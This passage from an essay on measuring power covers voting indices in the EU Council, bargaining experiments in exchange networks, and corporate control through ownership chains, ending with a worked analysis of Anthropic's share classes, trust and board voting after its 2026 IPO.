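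The reason is that voters' opinions change together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole region or country, and these shifts do not cancel out as separate coin tosses would. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the shifts by adjusting the results in all congressional districts so that each national election was a tie, and then assigning districts to states at random. In these artificial elections the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what it would be if votes were coin tosses.

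Across the real elections, a citizen's chance of being pivotal seems to fall roughly as n<sup>−0.9</sup>. A country with 100 times the population should then have about 63 times the votes, which is much closer to the 100 times of a proportional rule than to the 10 times of Penrose's square-root law. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. Their evidence concerns citizens voting in elections, not ministers voting in the Council, so it undermines the square-root law more directly than it undermines the Banzhaf index of a member state.

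Felsenthal and Machover defend the a priori approach. They argue that a constitution should last longer than any government or party, so its rules should be judged without regard to what the voters currently want. Dennis Leech adds that all combinations of votes should count equally because every voter has the right to choose either way.

Gelman and colleagues accept the first point. Nobody proposes giving Utah extra votes for president because it is reliably Republican. But they reply to Leech that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since a model in which neighbours tend to agree can be just as impartial. If this pattern appears in every electoral system examined, a constitution can take it into account without favouring anyone's current opinions. That seems right, and it means the a priori approach can be kept without assuming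 by default that each vote is a coin toss.

### Who writes the proposal

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argue that power indices ignore both what governments want and who controls the agenda. In 2001 they called for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies".

An example with the 1958 Council shows why the agenda matters. Suppose a policy can take any value from 0 to 10 and is now at 0. The governments' ideal values are 9 for Germany, 8 for the Netherlands, 7 for Luxembourg, 4 for France, 3 for Belgium and 2 for Italy. The Commission wants 10. A government accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its ideal as the current policy, which here means any value up to twice its ideal.

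The four most enthusiastic members have 11 votes, one too few, so the Commission also needs Belgium. Belgium accepts at most 6, so the Commission proposes 6. France would prefer 4, but an amendment needs unanimity and Germany would refuse. The Council passes 6 with 13 votes. France has a much higher index than Belgium, yet a small change in what France wants would not affect the result, while a rise in Belgium's ideal from 3 to 3.5 would allow the Commission to get 7.

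Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén turned this reasoning into a measure of power. They first work out the equilibrium, the result when everyone acts strategically under the procedure. An actor's power is the sensitivity of that result to a small change in the actor's preferences. In the example, Belgium's power is 2, because the result moves by two units for each unit that Belgium's ideal moves. Everyone else's power is zero, even the Commission's, since it would still propose 6 if it wanted 9. If the Commission wanted only 5, it would propose 5 and its power would be 1. To get an a priori measure, Napel and Widgrén average over many possible sets of preferences. For a simple yes-or-no vote, the measure reduces to the probability of being pivotal.

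In 2011 they compared this strategic measure with the standard indices for EU decisions. The two approaches gave quite similar results for the relative power of the member states, provided that the Commission's ideal points came from the same distribution as those of the governments. This partly answers Garrett and Tsebelis. The indices may work as a first approximation of how power is divided among governments, but they give no figure for the Commission, and the approximation could fail if the Commission consistently wants more integration than the governments do.

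The present rules still favour the Commission's proposals. A proposal from elsewhere generally needs the support of 20 states instead of 15, unless it comes from the EU's foreign policy chief. The rules also let losing minorities delay a vote, a power the indices don't measure. Under a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, which CVCE summarises, states can have a vote postponed for further discussion if they have 55% of the population needed for a blocking minority. That is just over 19% of the EU's population, so Germany and Croatia could together have a vote postponed.

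### Money, bargaining and likely coalitions

The strongest evidence that voting power matters in practice comes from the EU budget. Petróczy and Csató cite a 2004 study by Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén in which power politics explained as much as 90% of the member states' budget shares, though they add that the real role of power politics may be smaller. Research on disputes over particular laws offers less support, and some studies have found no relationship, or even a negative one, between a state's voting power and its bargaining success.

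*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which people with different blocks of votes traded support in supervised chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while their shares of the votes did not. Because a laboratory can remove many of the complications of real bargaining, the indices may be good at measuring the power that comes from votes alone, even if governments in Brussels also rely on expertise, alliances and favours.

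Several recent measures try to account for alliances by dropping the assumption that all groups of voters of the same size are equally likely. Petróczy and Csató describe work by Kleinowski (2024 and 2025) that treats the Commission as the agenda-setter and excludes some coalitions. In this model, the seven most populous states became much better able to form a blocking coalition after Brexit.

Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, allow for degrees of likelihood. They give every group S a cohesion score κ(S), which is high if its members could plausibly work together. In their version of the Banzhaf index, the probability that voter i joins the group S is

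p<sub>i</sub>(S) = κ(S ∪ {i})<sup>b</sup> / Σ<sub>T</sub> κ(T ∪ {i})<sup>b</sup>

where the sum covers all groups T of the other voters, and b controls how strongly cohesion affects the result. Voter i's power is the total probability of the groups in which i is pivotal. If all groups have the same cohesion, this is the ordinary absolute Banzhaf index. A second version keeps the Shapley-Shubik weight for each group size and uses cohesion only to divide that weight among groups of the same size.

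In a parliament with three parties, any two of which have a majority, each party has a normalised Banzhaf index of 1/3. If the first two parties refuse to work with the third, any group containing the third and another party has a cohesion of zero. If all other groups have a cohesion of 1, the normalised indices become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The third party loses all its power, although the voting rule and its number of seats have not changed.

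Someone has to supply the cohesion scores, and the result can depend heavily on them. In an earlier study, Lempp and Pitz calculated them from the distance between German parties on a left-right scale. Such scores make sense for measuring power in a particular parliament this year, but they are harder to defend when choosing a constitution, because a party that nobody will work with today may be in government after the next election.

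## Bargaining experiments: when the best-connected person is not the strongest

A voting index starts from a rule that determines which groups win. People who trade or bargain have no such rule, only a set of others they can deal with. In 1983 the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published experiments in which people in a network bargained over points, and the most central person did not do best. This contradicted what network researchers had long assumed, that the most central people would have the most power. They had some evidence from laboratory experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, in which group members could pass messages only along fixed channels and the most central member usually became the leader.

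### Five people and 24 points

The experiment used five people in a line:

end – intermediate – middle – intermediate – end

Any two neighbours on the line could divide 24 points if they agreed on a split. The two people at the ends could also make a deal with each other, but for only 8 points. Nobody could make more than one deal per round.

*Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) gives the average results. When an intermediate dealt with the middle person, the intermediate got 13.97 points and the middle person 10.03. When an intermediate dealt with an end, the intermediate got 15.43 and the end 8.57. Cook and her colleagues also simulated the bargaining on a computer, for this network and for three larger ones. In the larger networks, the middle person had three intermediates, each with one, two or three ends.

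| Network | Intermediate's points in a deal with the middle | Intermediate's points in a deal with an end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 people, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 people, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 people, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

The intermediates do well because every 24-point deal needs one of them. The group of five has only two intermediates, so the other three people compete for them, and one always misses out on a large deal. The middle person can choose between the two intermediates, but neither needs her, because each can deal with an end instead. In the simulation with 13 people, the intermediates got about the most they could expect from the ends. Two ends who share 8 points equally get 4 each, so an end has little reason to accept less than 4 of the 24.

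### Power as the other side's dependence

One of the four researchers had already published the theory behind the experiment. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub>

B depends more on A when B wants what A controls more, and less when B can get it elsewhere more easily. Someone who needs a loan to build a house depends heavily on the only bank in town, but hardly at all on one of ten competing banks.

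This power is a potential, so it exists even when A demands nothing. It therefore covers the case that Dahl's subtraction fails to capture, in which the student reads the book before the professor has threatened anyone. Two people can also have power over each other. Business partners who can't manage without each other have equal power, but it doesn't cancel out, because each can still get the other to do a great deal. Emerson called the difference P<sub>AB</sub> − P<sub>BA</sub> the power advantage. It is zero both for these partners and for two casual acquaintances who could drop each other tomorrow, so it doesn't show how much power each person has over the other.

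Emerson derived four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. The borrower can settle for a cheaper house or find another lender. The bank can come to value this customer more, or it can lose its other customers, for instance because the borrowers organise and negotiate together. In the experiment, the middle person and the two ends could organise by agreeing never to accept less than 12 points. They would then have to compensate whoever missed out in each round, or that person would be tempted to break the agreement.

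Emerson also objected to ranking the members of a community by power. He thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom, since X may dominate Y, and Y may dominate Z, while Z dominates X. This objection applies to any measure that gives each person a single number, including every centrality measure. It matters little for the line of five, where the intermediates have the advantage over both of their neighbours.

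### What the usual centralities predict

Four centralities are in common use:

- Degree is the number of links a person has.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through the person. If a pair has several shortest connections, each counts as a fraction.
- Closeness is 1 divided by the person's total distance, in links, from everyone else.
- Eigenvector centrality gives each person a score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores, so a link to a central person is worth more than a link to a marginal one.

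Eigenvector centrality solves λe<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>e<sub>j</sub>, where e<sub>i</sub> is person i's score, A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 if not, and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a nonzero solution. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* associates degree and eigenvector centrality with access, betweenness with brokerage, and closeness with efficiency. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measuring Degree of Centrality in Social Networks* (Grofman and Owen, 1982) builds a centrality measure from the Banzhaf index.

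For the line of five, counting only the 24-point links, the scores are:

| Centrality | End | Intermediate | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Closeness | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.167 |
| Eigenvector | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |

Degree ranks the middle person equal to the intermediates, and the other three measures rank her first. None of the four matches the order found in the experiment.

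### Bonacich's β

Bonacich, who had proposed eigenvector centrality in 1972, traced the problem to the assumption that strong neighbours make a person stronger. They do when the links carry information, because a well-informed neighbour has more to pass on. In bargaining, a neighbour with many options can hold out for a better deal, so a person does better with neighbours who have no one else to bargain with.

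Bonacich's new measure allows for both cases. Person i's score is

c<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> (α + βc<sub>j</sub>)

or, for everyone at once, c = α(I − βA)<sup>−1</sup>A**1**, where A is the table of links, I the identity matrix and **1** a column of ones. Each link is worth a fixed amount α plus β times the neighbour's own score. The number α only sets the scale. If β is positive, strong neighbours help, and if β is negative, they hurt. At zero, the measure simply counts links.

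For the line of five with α = 1, let x be the score of an end, y that of an intermediate and z that of the middle person. Then:

- x = 1 + βy
- y = 2 + β(x + z)
- z = 2 + 2βy

Substituting the other two equations into the one for y gives y = (2 + 3β)/(1 − 3β²), and x and z follow.

| β | End | Intermediate | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
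| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each intermediate's score exceeds the middle person's by −β/(1 − 3β²). Bonacich kept β small enough for the effects of distant links to die away, which in this network requires a β between −0.58 and 0.58. Within that range, the intermediates score higher than the middle person when β is negative and lower when it is positive.

A positive β can be read as the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With α = 1, a person's score is the expected number of messages that the person causes, directly or through others. The same applies to orders in a hierarchy. Suppose a company president has one subordinate, the head of the secretarial pool, who has two. The head scores 2 and the president 1 + 2β, so the president scores higher only if orders have a better than even chance of being passed down.

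A negative β cannot be interpreted as a probability. With a negative β, the formula counts a person's own links in her favour, her neighbours' links against her, and the links of her neighbours' neighbours in her favour again, with less weight at each step. The links of her neighbours' neighbours help her because a neighbour whose other partners have plenty of options is in a weaker position.

Researchers can often choose the sign of β before seeing results. It should be negative when a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, as it did in the experiment, and positive when exchange on one link depends on exchange on others. The size of β is harder to justify, and Rodan notes in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* that the literature gives little guidance on it.

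The measure also fails on one of the original networks. In the group of seven, the middle person has three links, each intermediate has two and each end has one. Each person's neighbours have twice as many links in total as that person, so the scores stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 whatever the value of β. The middle person therefore comes first, although the simulated intermediates earned more. Bonacich fixed this by letting the ends add to the intermediates' scores but not the reverse, which he admitted was ad hoc. Even then, the intermediates overtook the middle person only when β was about −0.4 or lower.

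### Counting paths

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed a rival index in 1988. They reasoned that a path of odd length helps a person and a path of even length hurts. A neighbour (length 1) is a possible partner, that neighbour's other partner (length 2) is a competitor, and someone who can draw the competitor away (length 3) is useful again. Shvydun's *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, gives the formula as

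GPI<sub>i</sub> = m<sub>i1</sub> − m<sub>i2</sub> + m<sub>i3</sub> − m<sub>i4</sub> + …

where m<sub>ik</sub> is the number of paths of length k that start at person i and have no other person in common. An intermediate in the line of five has two such paths of length 1, one of length 2 and one of length 3, which gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The middle person scores 2 − 2 = 0, and an end scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

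The scores for the group of seven are also 2 for an intermediate and 0 for everyone else, so the index works here without the repair that Bonacich's measure needed. But it gives the middle person and the ends the same score, although the middle person got more out of an intermediate than an end did in the experiment and all four simulations. Cook and her colleagues had also expected the two positions to be equal. Bonacich's measure separates them in the line of five, where the middle person's score is always twice an end's. According to Emanuelson, Lovaglia and colleagues argued in 1995 that more precise predictions must also account for the profit people expect to make.

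### Stable and balanced deals

Game theory predicts how people will split the points instead of giving each person a score. An outcome is stable if no two linked people could both do better by making a new deal with each other. The set of stable outcomes is called the core, which Elisa Bienenstock and Bonacich applied to exchange networks in 1992.

In the line of five with only the 24-point links, a middle person with no deal would accept a single point, so an intermediate who was getting less than 23 from an end would switch to her. The same argument applies if an end misses out. If people can divide points as finely as they like, the only stable outcome gives each intermediate all 24 points and everyone else nothing. The core therefore correctly predicts that the intermediates do best but far overstates their gains, since they got 14 or 15 points in the experiments.

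With the 8-point link between the ends, no outcome is stable. In a stable outcome, any two linked people together have at least as many points as their link is worth. Over the five links, this adds up to at least 4 × 24 + 8 = 104 points. That sum counts each person twice, so the group must have at least 52 points. But five people can make only two deals, worth 48 at most. Somebody can therefore always make a better offer, and the bargaining has no natural end. *Fast Convergence of Natural Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* cites a general test by Marilda Sotomayor, under which a stable outcome exists exactly when people could not raise the total value by making fractions of deals. Here, half a deal on each of the five links would be worth 52, more than the 48 from two whole deals.

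Elsewhere the core often allows too many outcomes to give a precise prediction. With four people in a line and 24 points per link, each of the two inner people can deal with the outer person beside her. If both inner people get the same amount, any amount from 12 to 24 is stable. In 1992, Cook and Yamagishi proposed choosing the balanced outcome, which depends on each person's outside option. This is the most she could get by luring another neighbour away from their current deal. In a balanced outcome, each partner gets her outside option plus half of what remains after both partners' outside options are subtracted from the link's points.

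If an inner person gets x, she could lure the other inner person away for slightly more than x, so her outside option is 24 − x. An outer person has no other neighbour and an outside option of zero. That leaves 24 − (24 − x) = x points to divide equally, so

x = (24 − x) + x/2

and x = 16. The outer person gets 8. If the deal fell through, the inner person would drop from 16 to 8 and the outer person from 8 to 0. Each would lose 8 points, so the two depend on the deal equally, which makes the balanced outcome a precise version of Emerson's idea of dependence. Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos proved in 2008 that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one, and they found an efficient way to compute it. Their theorem does not help with the original experiment, where neither exists once the 8-point link counts.

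### Thirty-six people and sixty seconds

Earlier experiments had tested these theories only on very small groups. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) ran 54 games with 36 people each. Each pair of linked people could share $2 if they agreed on a split within 60 seconds. Each person had a limit on the number of deals they could make, one in some games and higher in others.

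The effects were mostly in the direction that Bonacich and Markovsky's group had predicted. In the games on irregular networks with a limit of one deal, a person's share of a deal correlated at 0.59 with her own number of links and at −0.60 with her neighbours' average number of links. One network also tested the effect of people two steps away. It contained two groups of three people, all of whom had six links to neighbours with seven links each. For one group, those neighbours could also deal with people who had no other partner. This group got 35% of the money in its deals and the other group got 57%, even though the two positions looked the same on the players' screens.

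The splits were less unequal than balanced outcomes predict. In a balanced outcome, someone with two neighbours who have no other partner should get almost everything, because the two will undercut each other down to the smallest possible share. On the irregular networks where each person could make only one deal, this implied at least 30 deals in which one side took 98%, but only six were that lopsided. Over all the games, the average split was about 60 to 40, and a third of the 1,271 deals were exactly equal.

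Players also left 7.9% of the possible total unclaimed, more than half of it because pairs who could still have made a deal did not agree on one. Someone with no alternative can still refuse an insulting offer, and the other side then loses too. None of these models accounts for such refusals, which probably explains much of the gap between predicted and actual splits.

### What passes along the links

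A centrality measures power only when combined with a theory of what passes along the links, and on what terms. Chakraborty and colleagues showed this by keeping a network fixed and changing the rules. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours and could make one deal, the average split was about 54 to 46. They then gave players limits of one or three deals, alternating like the squares of a chessboard. The average split became 68 to 32, in favour of the players who could make only one deal. Someone who wants three deals needs more partners and can't be as choosy. In an earlier session without any limits, on many of the same networks as the main games, 82% of deals were equal. A centrality computed from the links alone would give a player on the grid the same score under all these rules.

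The form of exchange may also matter. Friends and colleagues often do each other favours without agreeing on what they will get in return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports a laboratory test of the prediction that people use a strong position less in such exchanges than in negotiations with binding agreements. The results supported the reasoning behind the prediction but only some of its details.

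In real networks, the effect of a person's links can also depend on who knows about the network. D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2025), in *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, had people from 24 Ugandan villages bargain in pairs, and compared the results with each person's number of links in the village's trade network. The number of links affected how much people demanded when only one of the two knew both positions, but not when both did. It affected earnings and the chance of an agreement in either case. Even where links bring power, having more links does not always bring more power. Manea gives an example of a market in which the best-connected person is in a weak position.

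Links between companies are harder to interpret, because the same link can carry information, credit or, for a shareholding, votes. William Roy and Bonacich studied links through shared directors among American railroads in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The powerful railroads were at the centres of separate blocs, while those at the centre of the whole network were not especially powerful. A railroad between blocs could look central in the whole network but be peripheral to each bloc.

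## Who controls a company: ownership chains and Anthropic's share classes

Unlike most other links between companies, shareholdings usually carry votes, so voting rules determine who wins a dispute in a network of owners. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a factory. Her claim on the factory's profits is 36% (0.6 × 0.6). But she can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the factory's, so she decides every ordinary vote at both. In a chain of four 51% holdings, the person at the top decides every ordinary vote at the last company with a claim to less than 7% of its profits.

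### 737 holders and 80% of the control

In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced such chains around the world. They started with 43,060 transnational companies in 2007 data from Orbis, a commercial database, and followed the shareholdings from each company both up to its shareholders and down to the companies it held shares in. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, joined by about a million ownership links.

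They tried three ways of turning shares into control. In the version behind their best-known figures, a holder with more than half of a company's shares controls all of it, and the other holders control nothing. If nobody has more than half, each holder's control equals its share. Control then passes up the chain. Holder i's total is

c<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> C<sub>ij</sub> (v<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>)

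where C<sub>ij</sub> is i's control over company j, between 0 and 1, and v<sub>j</sub> is the value of company j, measured by its revenue. If the factory has a revenue of $100 million and the holding company has no business of its own, the woman at the top controls $100 million, although her share of the profits is only 36%. The formula has the same form as Bonacich's measure with a β of 1, except that each link is worth the revenue of the company at its end instead of a fixed amount. Companies that own shares in each other need a correction, because the formula would otherwise count the same revenue every time it went round the loop.

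Vitali and her co-authors found that 737 holders held 80% of the control over the value of all the transnational companies. A group of 147 companies held nearly 40% and almost fully controlled itself. These companies belonged to a densely connected core whose members owned about three-quarters of one another's shares. Most of the core companies were financial. Barclays had the most control of any holder, about 4% of the total, followed by the fund managers Capital Group and FMR, the parent of Fidelity.

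The data are old, and the top 50 included Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008. A more basic objection is that the method adds up the control of shareholders who may not vote together. Suppose eleven fund managers each own 5% of a company, so the method counts them as having 55% of the control. They win every vote if they all vote the same way, but if they split six to five, their votes nearly cancel out and the other shareholders usually decide. Fund managers compete for clients and seldom act together, so the 40% figure is better read as what the 147 companies could control if they coordinated.

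Many of these managers also vote shares they hold for savers. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* distinguishes the ultimate controllers at the end of an ownership chain from the intermediaries that pass control along, and assesses how well each type of measure identifies them. It describes one measure of intermediaries, flow betweenness, in which a path's capacity is its smallest holding. A path with holdings of 60% and 20% therefore has a capacity of 20%, whereas multiplying the holdings would give 12%. Neither figure reflects that a holder of 60% of the votes can decide an ordinary vote, just as a holder of 100% can.

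### A vote at every company

The 50% threshold also causes errors. Suppose one shareholder has 30% of a company and 70 others have 1% each. Nobody has a majority, so the threshold rule gives the large shareholder 30% of the control. Her Shapley-Shubik index is 30/71, or 0.42. Her absolute Banzhaf index is above 0.999, because 70 people voting by coin toss almost never produce a majority large enough to defeat her. If the small shareholders vote independently, she controls the company in practice.

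The threshold rule can also credit control to someone who has none. Suppose investor A owns 25% of a company directly and 60% of a second company, which holds another 30% of the first. Investor B owns the remaining 45%. No direct holding in the first company exceeds half, so the rule credits A with 55% of the control and B with 45%. But A decides how the second company votes, so she controls 55% of the votes and B can never change a result.

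Dominik Karos and Hans Peters addressed such cases in 2015 by treating control of each company as a simple game among its shareholders. They then extended the lists of winning groups along the chains, so that a group also controls a company if the group and the companies it already controls together have enough votes. In the example, this gives A control of the first company. Their index, based on the Shapley-Shubik index, adds up a company's power over others and subtracts the power others have over it.

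The Network Power Index, which Takayuki Mizuno, Shohei Doi and Shuhei Kurizaki published in 2020, also combines voting games with ownership chains. It calculates each shareholder's voting power in a company and passes it up to whoever has power over that shareholder. Suppose a company has shareholders with 45%, 45% and 10%. Any two together have a majority, so each has a third of the power. If the 10% shareholder is itself a company with owners of 45%, 45% and 10%, each of those owners has a third of that third. The smallest has a claim to 1% of the first company's profits but a ninth of the power over it.

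All of these methods require the number of votes each share carries. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article also describes Anthropic's own share structure, which goes well beyond two classes.

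### Five classes of stock

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, keeps the same structure.

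| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
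| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created it to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Ownership figures alone would be misleading about who controls Anthropic. The company gave its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million Class N shares. According to Lichtenberg, that is about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.4%. Under the threshold rule of Vitali et al., each founder would have 1.4% of the control, and the trust would have none because its share has no economic value. Amazon and Google would get control in proportion to their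 Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.

### The founders' vote

The Class F share decides any general matter that needs a simple majority, because the other shares together have only 49.9% of the votes. Seven founders control it: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four can control the result, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Together, those four would own less than 6% of the company, and a little over 1% after each gives away the 80% of their equity they have pledged.

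If all seven founders vote yes or no, each is pivotal when the other six split three to three. This happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, so each founder has an absolute Banzhaf index of 20/64, or 0.313. Each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/7. Both indices are zero for everyone else, including Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder but who is not a member of the founders' company.

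The figure of 0.313 assumes that the founders vote independently, although Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. If they always voted the same way, their joint index would be 0.625, and each of the other five founders would have an index of 0.25.

Public shareholders can still gain power if the founders disagree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. A motion with 60% of Class A votes would then also get 60% of the Class F votes, so the majority of Class A would decide.

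When all seven founders vote, one side always has at least four votes. If one founder leaves, the other six can tie, and the Class A shareholders break the tie. If we count these shareholders as a single voter, they then have the same power as each remaining founder, because the rule works like a majority vote among seven members.

| Founders remaining | When a motion passes | Each founder's absolute Banzhaf index | Class A shareholders' index, as one voter |
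|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 founders in favour | 0.313 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 founders, or 3 and Class A | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 3 founders | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 founders, or 2 and Class A | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2 founders | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fewer than 3 for 90 days | A majority of Class A | No special vote | 1 |

Class A shareholders therefore gain power when the first founder leaves, lose it when the second leaves and regain it when the third does. Their share of the votes stays at 49.9% until the Class F share lapses.

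The founders also vote as Class A shareholders, but their personal shares matter only in a tie, and equal holdings on the two sides would cancel out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has some extra Class A votes because two irrevocable proxies let him vote shares belonging to two charities. These votes cannot change the result of an ordinary vote while all seven founders take part, just as North Hempstead's 21 votes could not change a result in the usual account of the Nassau board. They could help to decide a vote if six founders split three to three.

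### Who chooses the directors

Despite the founders' majority, the trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article the Swiss magazine Bilanz published just before the filing. The Class F share determines who fills the other three seats.

In October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. If it chooses directors by a majority of its sitting members, three of the four must agree. Each trustee is then pivotal in three of the eight ways the others can vote, which gives an absolute Banzhaf index of 3/8. Adding a fifth trustee would leave that index unchanged but lower each trustee's Shapley-Shubik index from 1/4 to 1/5. The founders' company has no power over the directors the trust chooses, and the trustees have no power over the rest of the board.

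Having chosen most of the directors, the trust may still not get its way on the board. This depends on whether the directors vote in blocs:

- If all seven directors vote independently, each has an absolute Banzhaf index of 0.313.
- If the trust's four directors always vote together, they win every vote and the other three have no power.
- If the other three always vote together and the trust's four do not, the bloc of three has an index of 14/16, and each of the trust's directors has only 2/16.

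In the last case, the three need only one ally among the trust's four directors. The index of the side with fewer seats can thus range from zero to 0.875 under the same voting rule. Directors also have legal duties of their own, and they may not vote as the trustees or founders who chose them would like.

An empty board seat can affect voting power as much as a bloc can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the company went public. Shareholders had elected three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The chief executive could break ties, which made his vote worth two and gave him an absolute Banzhaf index of 20/32, against 8/32 for each of the other five directors. With all seven seats filled, his index would have been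 20/64, the same as everyone else's.

The trust could have ended this advantage by appointing a fourth director. An index based on the trust's right to appoint directors would therefore have given a different result for the same board than one based on the directors it had already appointed.

### Changing the trust's powers

The trustees' power also depends on how easily others can change the rules. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined, the company could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trust belonged to every group that could make this change, so it had a veto. But loops expected the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, to let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust without its consent.

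In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that, after the offering, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Neither group can do so alone, and the trust cannot veto their decision.

In a simplified version of this rule, a change needs the approval of at least four of the seven founders and a majority of the employees' Class E votes, and the employees count as one voter. A founder is pivotal when the other six founders are tied and the employees vote yes, which has probability 10/64. The employees are pivotal whenever the founders approve the change, which has probability 1/2, and the trustees' index is zero.

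The real majorities may be higher, which would affect the two standard indices differently. If the change needed five founders instead of four, each founder's absolute Banzhaf index would fall from 0.156 to 0.117, because one founder's vote would decide the outcome less often. But each founder's Shapley-Shubik index would rise from 0.071 to 0.089, because the founders would gain bargaining power relative to the employees.

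### Why the decisions need separate indices

The absolute Banzhaf indices for these decisions, with the simplified rule for changing the trust's powers, are:

| Voter | Ordinary shareholder vote | Trust's board seats | Other board seats | Changing the trust's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | 0.313 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Each of four trustees | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Employees, as one voter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
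| Other Class A shareholders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average over the columns would need a weight for each decision, which the voting rules do not supply. With only ordinary votes and the trust's board seats included, a founder's average is higher than a trustee's if the board seats get less than about 45% of the weight, and lower if they get more. Dahl had the same difficulty in comparing a student's exam with a parking space.

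Weights would not solve the problem completely, because the decisions affect one another. If directors chosen by the trust take decisions that the founders dislike, the founders may seek the employees' support for limiting the trust. Trustees who expect this may choose directors whom the founders find acceptable. The founders would then have influenced the trust's choices even though their index for those seats is zero. Measuring this influence would require a model of the whole sequence, including what each group wants and what it expects the others to do.

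According to "loops", trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so today's trustees can shape the trust long after they leave. The founders' special vote lasts only while at least three of them remain. The founders may therefore have more control than the trust over the next year, but the trust may have more after several decades, unless someone has changed its powers by then.

### Power without a vote

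The voting rules don't cover many of the company's decisions. According to Popular AI, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Executives and staff decide how to train Claude, what to charge for it and which requests it should refuse. A trustee who objects can help replace directors, who can in turn replace executives, but this is a slow way to influence a product launch. Before the company went public, the trust also had a right to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Such a right doesn't change a voting index, but it lets the trust act through its directors before a decision becomes irreversible.

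Business partners can also have power without votes. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Emerson measures one side's power by the other side's dependence, which suits these relationships better than a voting index. A partner has more power over Anthropic if the same money or chips would be harder to find elsewhere.

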